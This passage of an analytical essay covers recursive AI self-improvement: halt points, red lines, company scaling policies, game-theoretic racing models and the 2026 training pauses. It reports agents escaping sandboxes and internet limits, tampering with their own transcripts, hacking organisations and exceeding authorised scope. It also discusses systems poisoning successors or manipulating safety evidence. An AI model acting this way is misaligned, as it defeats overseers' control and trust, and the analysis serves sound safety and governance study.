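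The index measures general capability, so it may miss the changes that matter most in self-design experiments. A model that gained two points by learning to choose good research problems could be much more dangerous in these experiments than one that gained several points by improving at subjects unrelated to AI research.

Even a perfect measure of research ability would leave D unknown. If informed estimates of the danger level ranged from 170 to 190, a team that relied on the middle estimate, 180, would stop at 173, which is already 3 points above the lowest. To be safe on the lowest estimate, the team would have to stop at 163. The margin should therefore also include uncertainty about D, which could easily exceed the other two terms combined.

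D can also change, because it depends on what people could do to stop a system. Better computer security should raise it, and giving AI systems control of more factories or laboratories should lower it. A team should review its estimate of D before each generation, but it should be much quicker to lower the halt point than to raise it. Otherwise, the halt point will rise whenever the system gets near it.

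Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that you can hardly see your own hand. He argues that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 isn't enough and that you have to stop the car. The safety margin corresponds to the car's stopping distance. Driving more slowly shortens that distance, which helps a driver who can see the edge in time. Häggström's argument depends on the fog being too thick for that, and given today's estimates of the danger level, he is probably right.

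### Proposals for the line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines, limits that no developer should cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to an AI that builds a successor as well as one that edits itself. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, gave unauthorised self-improvement as an example of what to prohibit and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

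The Beijing wording is stricter than it first appears, because it requires human assistance as well as approval. A manager can approve a proposal in a few seconds, but assistance means that people still do part of the work. The phrase "be able to" is harder to apply, because it covers what a system could do as well as what it does. The most convincing way to show that a system can improve itself without help is to let it try, which the red line is supposed to prevent. A developer would therefore need to stop earlier, based on weaker evidence.

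*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose safety policies cover the risk of AI self-improvement. But according to the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* of the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy non-profit, there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute is trying to set thresholds for these responses with developers, evaluators and governments. It expects self-improvement to come from many compounding changes to models, tools and the systems that connect agents, rather than from one breakthrough. If so, a series of thresholds with increasingly strong responses makes more sense than a single threshold.

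In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the institute's Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model could be fairly safe when it suggests experiments to a researcher, and dangerous when it can start training runs and choose which result replaces it. A threshold based only on the model's score would not distinguish between these cases.

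Who sets the threshold also matters, because a company that sets its own halt point has a financial interest in setting it one generation higher. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading AI companies have largely defined the existing risk thresholds, and argues that a broader group should define them.

However, a broader group may not find it easy to agree. In October 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI asked a working group to list specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist who took part, describes the exercise in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others, all sceptical, filled a spreadsheet with conditions over two sessions. Some wanted the world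 to reduce its cyber vulnerabilities first, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. Somebody wanted an assurance that the new system wouldn't launch space probes and colonise most of the universe, and Conitzer doesn't think it was a joke.

Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so widely because people were picturing different outcomes. In the mildest, the result is a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. In another, it runs factories and robots, but people can still follow its reasoning. In the most extreme, it understands the world in ways that people can't grasp, and asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity might be a reasonable condition for the mildest outcome but almost irrelevant to the most extreme.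 Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show which outcome to expect, and he wants that to be clearer before anyone proceeds.

The group had to agree on when to proceed, though, which is harder than agreeing on when to stop. To proceed, people need to agree that every serious danger has been dealt with, whereas they can agree to stop for completely different reasons. Somebody worried about hacking and somebody worried about incomprehensible machines could both accept that a series should end when its supervisors no longer understand the changes they are approving.

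### Approval without understanding

Supervisors may not admit that they have reached that point, or even know it. Conitzer imagines a loop in which the AI does all the work and people only approve its proposed steps. Eventually they struggle to follow what is happening, but they let the loop continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding whether to grant bail who learns that an opaque AI has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system on a familiar question, researchers will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman system's claims about its successor.

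This is a strong objection to any rule that counts signatures, but a weaker one to a rule that tests the people who sign. A team could mix deliberately flawed changes in with the real ones and record how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 45 out of 50 at the start and only 30 a few generations later, their approval would have lost much of its value. The team could set its halt point at 40. The test would probably overstate the reviewers' ability, since a system near human level could make subtler mistakes than people thought to plant. But it would at least show when approval had become a formality.

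The default decision also matters. If reviewers must find a fault to reject a change, the team will adopt changes that the reviewers don't understand. Requiring reviewers to explain a change before they approve it would keep those changes out, but it would also limit the loop to the speed of human understanding, and the team would lose much of the benefit of having AI do the research. A company with competitors close behind will find this very hard to accept.

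### When somebody else can take the last step

Why should one team stop if others will carry on? A team that stops just below human level has already done most of the work for its rivals, who may need only one more generation to reach that level and may learn how from the team's published results. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to agree.

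Conitzer uses a simple game to examine this argument. Two players each decide whether to go ahead. Going ahead brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players, while the other player's run brings no benefit. Conitzer considers the case in which the damage from two runs adds up and the case in which a second run adds nothing, and suspects that the truth is in between. We can cover all of these cases by letting s be the share of the damage that a second run adds, from 0 to 1. A player who goes ahead then gains or loses

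- 1 − r, if the other player stops;
- 1 − s × r, if the other player goes ahead.

| Damage (r) | Share added by a second run (s) | Gain from going ahead if the other stops | Gain from going ahead if the other goes ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Both go ahead and both benefit |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Both go ahead, though both would be better off if neither did |
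| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Both stop |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Each does whatever it expects the other to do |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | Both stop |

The second row is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race, but it applies only when the danger is moderate. Once r is above 1, going ahead makes sense only if the other player is also going ahead and s × r is below 1. To justify going ahead, a player who expects damage of 10 would need to believe that a second run adds less than a tenth of that.

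Someone could believe this because, if two laboratories use similar methods, their experiments might be safe or fatal for the same reasons, and s would be close to 0. Conitzer compares this case to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But once one of them does, a flammable house will burn down anyway, so the other might as well light some too. He thinks people could end up in this absurd position out of habit, because they had always lit smaller candles without trouble.

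The two neighbours have an easier problem than two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each wants to stop as long as the other does, so neither has a reason to cheat, but they still need a reliable way to check on each other. Laboratories in the same position would need inspections more than punishments.

The game's least realistic assumption may be that both players agree about the danger. A company that estimates r at 0.25 will go ahead whatever its more worried rival does, and inspections won't change that decision. The company most optimistic about the risk then takes the last step, and it is also the one most likely to have underestimated the risk.

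A lower halt point makes this less of a problem. At the recent rate of progress on the Epoch index, a rival starting 7 points below the danger level would reach it in about half a year, and one starting 21 points below would take a year and a half. Other people would have more time to notice and respond. But the team would learn less from its own experiments, because it would never study the systems closest to human level.

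The team also has to protect the last system it built before stopping, because anyone who stole it could continue the series from there without repeating the earlier generations. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside a laboratory already have insider access to its most sensitive code, data and models. A compromised research agent could therefore help an outsider restart a series that the team had ended.

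## What AI companies have promised, and when they have stopped

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on dangerous capabilities that includes a threshold for AI that does AI research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, and Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. But neither company gave a self-improvement threshold as its reason for stopping.

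### Thresholds for automated research

The policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in force since July 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the line | High: a model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist, or new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | Models that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly owes a lot to AI | A model that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, or AI use that substantially speeds up progress |
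| Who judges | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security, monitoring and alignment work; a delay only in certain competitive situations | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

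OpenAI's Critical level comes with the clearest commitment to halt, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing its own standard and deciding that it has met that standard. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework never defines which safeguards would be good enough. The framework also gives no way to tell a superhuman research scientist from today's models, which already beat people at many narrow tasks. Self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 that no outside organisation had evaluated.

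Safeguards required only before release, like those at OpenAI's High level, do little to limit self-design, because a model can build its successor without being released. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. But when OpenAI revised the framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release even a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

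Anthropic defines a doubling as making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the company uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubling would mean achieving that in one year. Researchers who became twice as productive might fall well short of this, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results.

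The two companies' thresholds are far apart. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is just short of Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, but far below OpenAI's, a fivefold speed-up. The same acceleration at OpenAI would still leave it far from its Critical level by that measure.

Anthropic's doubling counts only if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026, Anthropic considered a case in which AI makes research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dry up and the overall pace stays level. It decided that this would not cross the line. The test is therefore closer to asking whether the gain ratio is above 1 than to asking how much of the research AI does. (A company that had automated nearly everything at a level pace would probably still cross the line by the other route, because its models could replace its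 research staff.)

When the line is crossed, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats from people or AI systems. It will also audit its models' alignment and have an outsider review its published account of the risks. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following it alone. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own.

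### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't meet them.

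Anthropic's tests were originally supposed to leave a sixfold safety buffer in scale between its current models and a dangerous threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also admits that its evaluations in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but said that this was getting harder to conclude with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

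Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

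Most of the time neither promise will apply. Several companies are usually within a few months of one another, and the second situation is ruled out if even one of them has doubtful safety measures or measures that outsiders can't assess. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

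Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep the old commitment. But he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Karnofsky argued for the rewrite and thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start. He may be right that the old pledge wouldn't have survived real competitive pressure. Still, a halt that rivals can count on is useful to them too, because it gives them a reason to stop at the same point, and a halt that depends on what everyone else is doing can't give them that reason.

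### Meeting the threshold without stopping

Anthropic's threshold had its first real test within nine months. The company's August 2026 risk report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought in November that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

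Anthropic said on 10 November, in a document for its stock market flotation, that it had determined it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the safety report assessed a single model and the later determination was about where the research is going.

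Acting on a forecast makes sense because measurements of pace lag so far behind, and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it didn't let METR publish the forecasts METR had seen.

The policy doesn't require a halt, so none followed automatically. Some of the planned safeguards were already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had finished one of them in October, a system that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead would have been hard to invoke, because the company could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody was close behind. In September,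 Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had said that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The stops of 2026

OpenAI's first stop came in August. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Work on Astra could continue only where it met stricter controls.

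Experts had already disagreed about where the Critical line was. One told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI might need to see a more serious kind of break-in before the threshold applied. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the July attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain much more. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. Reaching a Critical threshold had led to stricter controls and a few weeks' delay.

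The second stop was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

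A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since published a safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, so it continued developing Astra models after dropping that version.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause covered only part of its work, and its models kept getting better at AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July,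 another in August or September and a third in September or October. Those models accounted for much of the acceleration METR measured.

Anthropic's later pause came closest to a halt over self-improvement. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

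Amodei announced the delay in an essay about the dangers of self-improvement, less than three weeks after Anthropic said it had met its research threshold. But he described the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety, not prompted by any incident, and he didn't say the threshold required it. The threshold may well have influenced the decision, but if so, it served as a warning for managers to weigh with other considerations, rather than as a point at which work had to stop.

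The other stops followed incidents or worrying tests. Both companies whose agents attacked somebody were right to stop, but they stopped only after the attack, and an incident at the danger level might leave nobody able to respond. Apart from the shelved release, the stops were temporary, and each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to start again. None of these stops ended a capability series at a limit that somebody else had set beforehand.

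### Making the case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before each frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where a regulator can reject the argument. The main change is that a run wouldn't begin until somebody had shown that it should, whereas under a capability threshold, work continues until somebody shows that the threshold has been crossed.

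This would help with the problem that a halt point can only apply to a system that already exists. Before each generation of a self-design experiment, the team would have to argue that the successor could not exceed their control, even if it improved as much as they thought possible. Because nobody would have built that model yet, they would have to extrapolate. They might manage this for a small step from a well-understood system. Near human level, they often could not, and the experiment would stop there even if nobody knew the exact danger level.

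Who assesses the argument matters a great deal. Anthropic moved from fixed lists of safeguards to strong arguments in its February rewrite, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It also raises a problem that is worst for self-design. By the time AI systems do most of the research, they may also be producing much of the evidence in the safety case, and they may be able to manipulate it. An assessor would have to examine where each piece of evidence came from as carefully as what it showed.

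### Why a company may not stop alone

Anthropic dropped its pledge on the grounds that pausing alone might make things worse. Conitzer's game helps show when a company would be right to go ahead because others will. In the game, a player who goes ahead gains 1, and each run does damage r to both players. If the damage from two runs adds up, going ahead changes a player's result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, and each ends up with 1 − 2r if both go ahead.

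If r is below 1/2, both players go ahead and end up better off, because 1 − 2r is positive. If r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player still gains by going ahead but both lose when both do it. If r is above 1, going ahead hurts even the player who does it, so a player who understood the danger would stop without any agreement.

If the two runs share some of their risk, the second adds only a fraction s of the damage, and the ranges shift. If both players go ahead, each gets 1 − (1 + s) × r. The Prisoner's Dilemma then begins at r = 1/(1 + s) and still ends at r = 1. When r is between 1 and 1/s, each player does best to copy the other.

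| Share of damage a second run adds (s) | Both gain by going ahead | Prisoner's Dilemma | Each does best to copy the other | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the damage adds up) | r below 0.5 | r from 0.5 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| 0.5 | r below 0.67 | r from 0.67 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| 0 (fully shared) | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

When the risk is fully shared, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. For any r above 1, it is a Stag Hunt, like the example of the two neighbours with the flammable house. Conitzer reports that some people at the FAR.AI event argued against calling the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that most attendees would have put r well above 1.5. If they are right, a company's only possible reason to go ahead is that it expects someone else to.

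Anthropic's policy allows for the argument that a second run adds little damage, which the company calls marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints most of the board. It makes sense to require more approval here, because this argument can justify continuing at almost any level of danger.

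But the game leaves out Anthropic's claim that a careful company makes its rivals' runs safer by staying at the front. Suppose the careful company's presence reduces the damage from the rival's run by 0.6, perhaps because the rival copies its safeguards. With r at 1.5 and damage that adds up, going ahead beside a rival would otherwise leave the company 0.5 worse off, but with this reduction it gains 0.1. However, both companies can believe they are the careful one. If both act on that belief and are wrong, each ends up with 1 − 3 = −2.

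Commercial pressure works in the same direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's IPO filing as a plan to "close the loop" of self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, due in the year to September 2027, or about $8 billion every six weeks. The company can use idle chips for other work during a pause, but its investors will expect most of them to be used to earn money or build the next model.

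In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tried to change what AI companies expect of each other. He argued that developers must improve their models more slowly and use the extra time for safety. He proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators on its own, and METR's study came out of that kind of access. As Mowshowitz reads the flotation document, Anthropic will do the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does too. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

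Public support like this could be nearly enough in a Stag Hunt if there were a way to verify it, but it would achieve very little in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The events that followed don't fit either game neatly. Anthropic delayed its next model with no guarantee that anyone else would do the same, while Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Stopping for that long does set a company back, and it is evidence that a company can stop alone for a while. But a lead usually lasts longer than six weeks, so this doesn't show that a company would stop for long enough to lose its lead. At the recent rate on the Epoch index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than a quarter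 of the 7-point margin calculated earlier.

In his November essay, Amodei therefore asked Congress to write his 60-to-90-day waiting period into law and let a qualified agency extend it. He wrote that no AI company should let a model build its successor without human involvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thinks the rules would favour large companies that can afford the lawyers. These are fair worries about any regulator, and a law in one country would not cover developers in others. But an agency that could extend the wait would at least take the decision to restart away from the company that had stopped.

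## Whether to test the key assumptions at all

OpenAI's proposal would have developers argue that a training run is safe before they start it. For some experiments, that argument would have to assume the result being tested. A team testing whether values survive self-design at the danger level can't cite their survival as evidence that the experiment is safe.

This circularity is behind an argument that nobody should run certain direct tests at all. It has four premises:

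1. Only a direct test can settle some of the key assumptions.
2. If the assumption is false, the test may do irreversible harm.
3. The knowledge gained is worth less than that expected harm.
4. People can make the decisions at stake without it.

"The assumption" here means the reassuring version of each claim, namely that improvement levels off, that values survive, or that a roughly aligned designer fixes its own flaws in its successors.

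### Whether only a direct test would settle it

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why alignment is hard to test any other way. Researchers can't safely put an advanced system in a situation where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results show about the advanced system. There is no clear rule for scoring that judgement, and people may be consistently bad at it.

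Scientists often learn things without testing them directly, though. Astronomers know roughly how hot the centre of the Sun is because they have a theory that has held up wherever they could check it. A comparable theory of how AI systems form and keep their values would make direct tests unnecessary, but nobody has one yet.

A direct test might not settle the matter either. A disaster would refute the assumption, but a system that behaved well through 20 generations above the danger level might only be waiting for a better opportunity, so good behaviour could never quite confirm the assumption. This weakens the premise as stated but strengthens the case against testing, because researchers would take the full risk for a test that might not give them an answer.

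### Whether the harm would be irreversible

Above the danger level, this is true almost by definition, since nobody could reliably stop or undo a failed experiment. The main dispute is whether good containment could keep an experiment below that level. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments consider requiring some tests of automated AI research to take place on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world.

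An air gap is much stronger than the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, when they also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But researchers will carry an automated laboratory's results across the gap themselves, because they want to use them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. It could do this by putting a subtle flaw in a training method that people then adopt.

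Salib would expect less harm, because a system that understood the danger of a stronger successor might refuse to build one. He thinks regulators should therefore concentrate harder on the other risks of AI rather than relax. In a direct test, the experimenters would also be trying hard to get the system to continue.

### The break-even arithmetic

Suppose a direct test brings a benefit B if the assumption is true and a loss L if it is false, and let p be the probability that it is false. The test has a positive expected value when

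(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0, which means p < B / (B + L)

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. If B is 1 and L is 999, the limit is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The team would have to be 99.9% sure of the answer before running the experiment meant to find it.

This compares testing now with never getting the benefit. A team can usually wait, do safer research first and still get most of the benefit later. Suppose waiting loses only 2% of B, as a ten-year delay would if the benefits lasted 500 years. Testing now then gains only 0.02, while the possible loss is still 999. The limit becomes 0.02 / (0.02 + 999), or about 0.002% (one in 50,000).

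Now suppose that if this team doesn't run the test, somebody else will with probability 0.9. If the assumption is false, holding back then prevents only 10% of the expected loss, or 99.9. The limit rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 99.9), or about 0.02%. If somebody else were certain to run the test, holding back would prevent nothing and any gain would justify going ahead, as in Conitzer's flammable house example.

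| Loss, if the benefit is 1 | Limit on p if the alternative is never | Limit if waiting forfeits 2% | Limit if others also run the test with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The size of the loss matters most. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is a badly damaged internet might accept the top row, but someone who expects human extinction would find even the bottom row too permissive. Containment that worked nine times out of ten would cut the expected loss to a tenth and raise the 0.1% limit to about 1%.

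The 0.9 probability that others would go ahead also depends partly on what the team does. If the team held back publicly and this lowered the probability to 0.5, its restraint would prevent half of the loss and the limit would drop to 0.004%. A team that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed will therefore overestimate how much risk it can justify.

### Whether the decisions can wait for an answer

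Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, prepare ways to slow it, and plan for the effects on society. These steps make sense if an intelligence explosion is reasonably likely, even if nobody is sure of it.

A small example shows how little a definite answer might add. Suppose precautions cost 1, runaway improvement without them would cause a loss of 100, and the chance of runaway improvement is 10%. Skipping the precautions has an expected loss of 10, so people should take them. A perfectly reliable forecast would let people skip them in the nine cases out of ten when they weren't needed, so it is worth 0.9. If people got the forecast by running the loop without precautions, they would have a 10% chance of causing the loss of 100, which is an expected loss of 10. Even with containment that worked nine times out of ten, the expected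 loss would be 1, still more than the forecast is worth.

The obvious weakness of the example is that its precautions require far less sacrifice than halting a whole industry would, and a government might reasonably want better evidence before halting one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that if improvement does compound, a few companies or countries could gain a great deal of power before most people noticed. They think it is urgent to find out whether it does.

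Some of the missing evidence is already in company accounts. Chan and colleagues point out that economists could estimate how strongly AI research accelerates itself if they knew how each company divides its research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers. Requiring companies to report those figures could provide this evidence without an experiment.

People need a direct answer to decide whether to let a fully autonomous loop run at the danger level, but a direct test can't provide one beforehand, because running the test means letting the loop run.

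### How much indirect tests can show

In a toy world, researchers can run every step of the loop on something harmless. Conitzer tried a very simple version as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a series of them, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it. Researchers could run loops like this hundreds of times and plant flaws in advance to see which ones survive. But a tiny model can't plan around its overseers, so researchers can learn little from the results about systems that can.

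Researchers can also use a strong system but isolate one part of the loop. Ho and Whitfill propose several such experiments to test whether improvement compounds. One would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each discovers. Another would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and a third would measure how much past progress came from better data. They concede that testing at the largest scale would take a training run as big as those of the leading companies. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it would be more useful to study what stops AI from automating research tasks, such as its difficulty learning on the job.

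In the most impressive test of an isolated part, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one in about half an hour on a single chip. They saw their scores on several benchmarks but never the test questions. A separate program rejected any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

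For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the original model on a hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts.

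This is good evidence that AI systems can repair faults that people have already identified and learned to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the 2026 paper on the same study, notes that nobody tested whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In self-design, each new generation might go through a lot of that training.

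A third option is to limit a strong system deliberately. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the danger to the combination of three properties: autonomy, generality, and intelligence that matches or exceeds that of the best people. Researchers could leave one out, for example by studying a system that is excellent at designing models but can't start a training run. This would be safer, but they would still have to guess how the same system would behave once it could start one.

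Suppose p, the chance that an assumption is false, starts at 10%. A team runs an indirect test that always gives a good result if the assumption is true, and gives a good result 20% of the time if it is false. After one good result, p falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or 2.2%. Three good results from independent tests would bring it to 0.09%, just under the 0.1% limit, and six would bring it under 0.002%.

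Unfortunately, the tests may all miss the same thing. Suppose some ways for the assumption to be false would appear only in systems at the danger level. In those cases every indirect test would give a good result, so p could never fall below a certain floor:

| Share of failures that only dangerous systems would show | Lowest p the team can reach from 10% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
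| 100% | 10% |

More tests of the same sort can't lower the floor. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem about safety assessments in general, which can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is sound, because the pieces share assumptions. A team would do better to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a theory that predicts which failures appear only in strong systems.

### The hazard of success

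A direct test can also do harm if it succeeds. If a team ran the self-design loop with AI near human level and each generation improved by more than the last, the team would have a self-improving system and would know how to build another.

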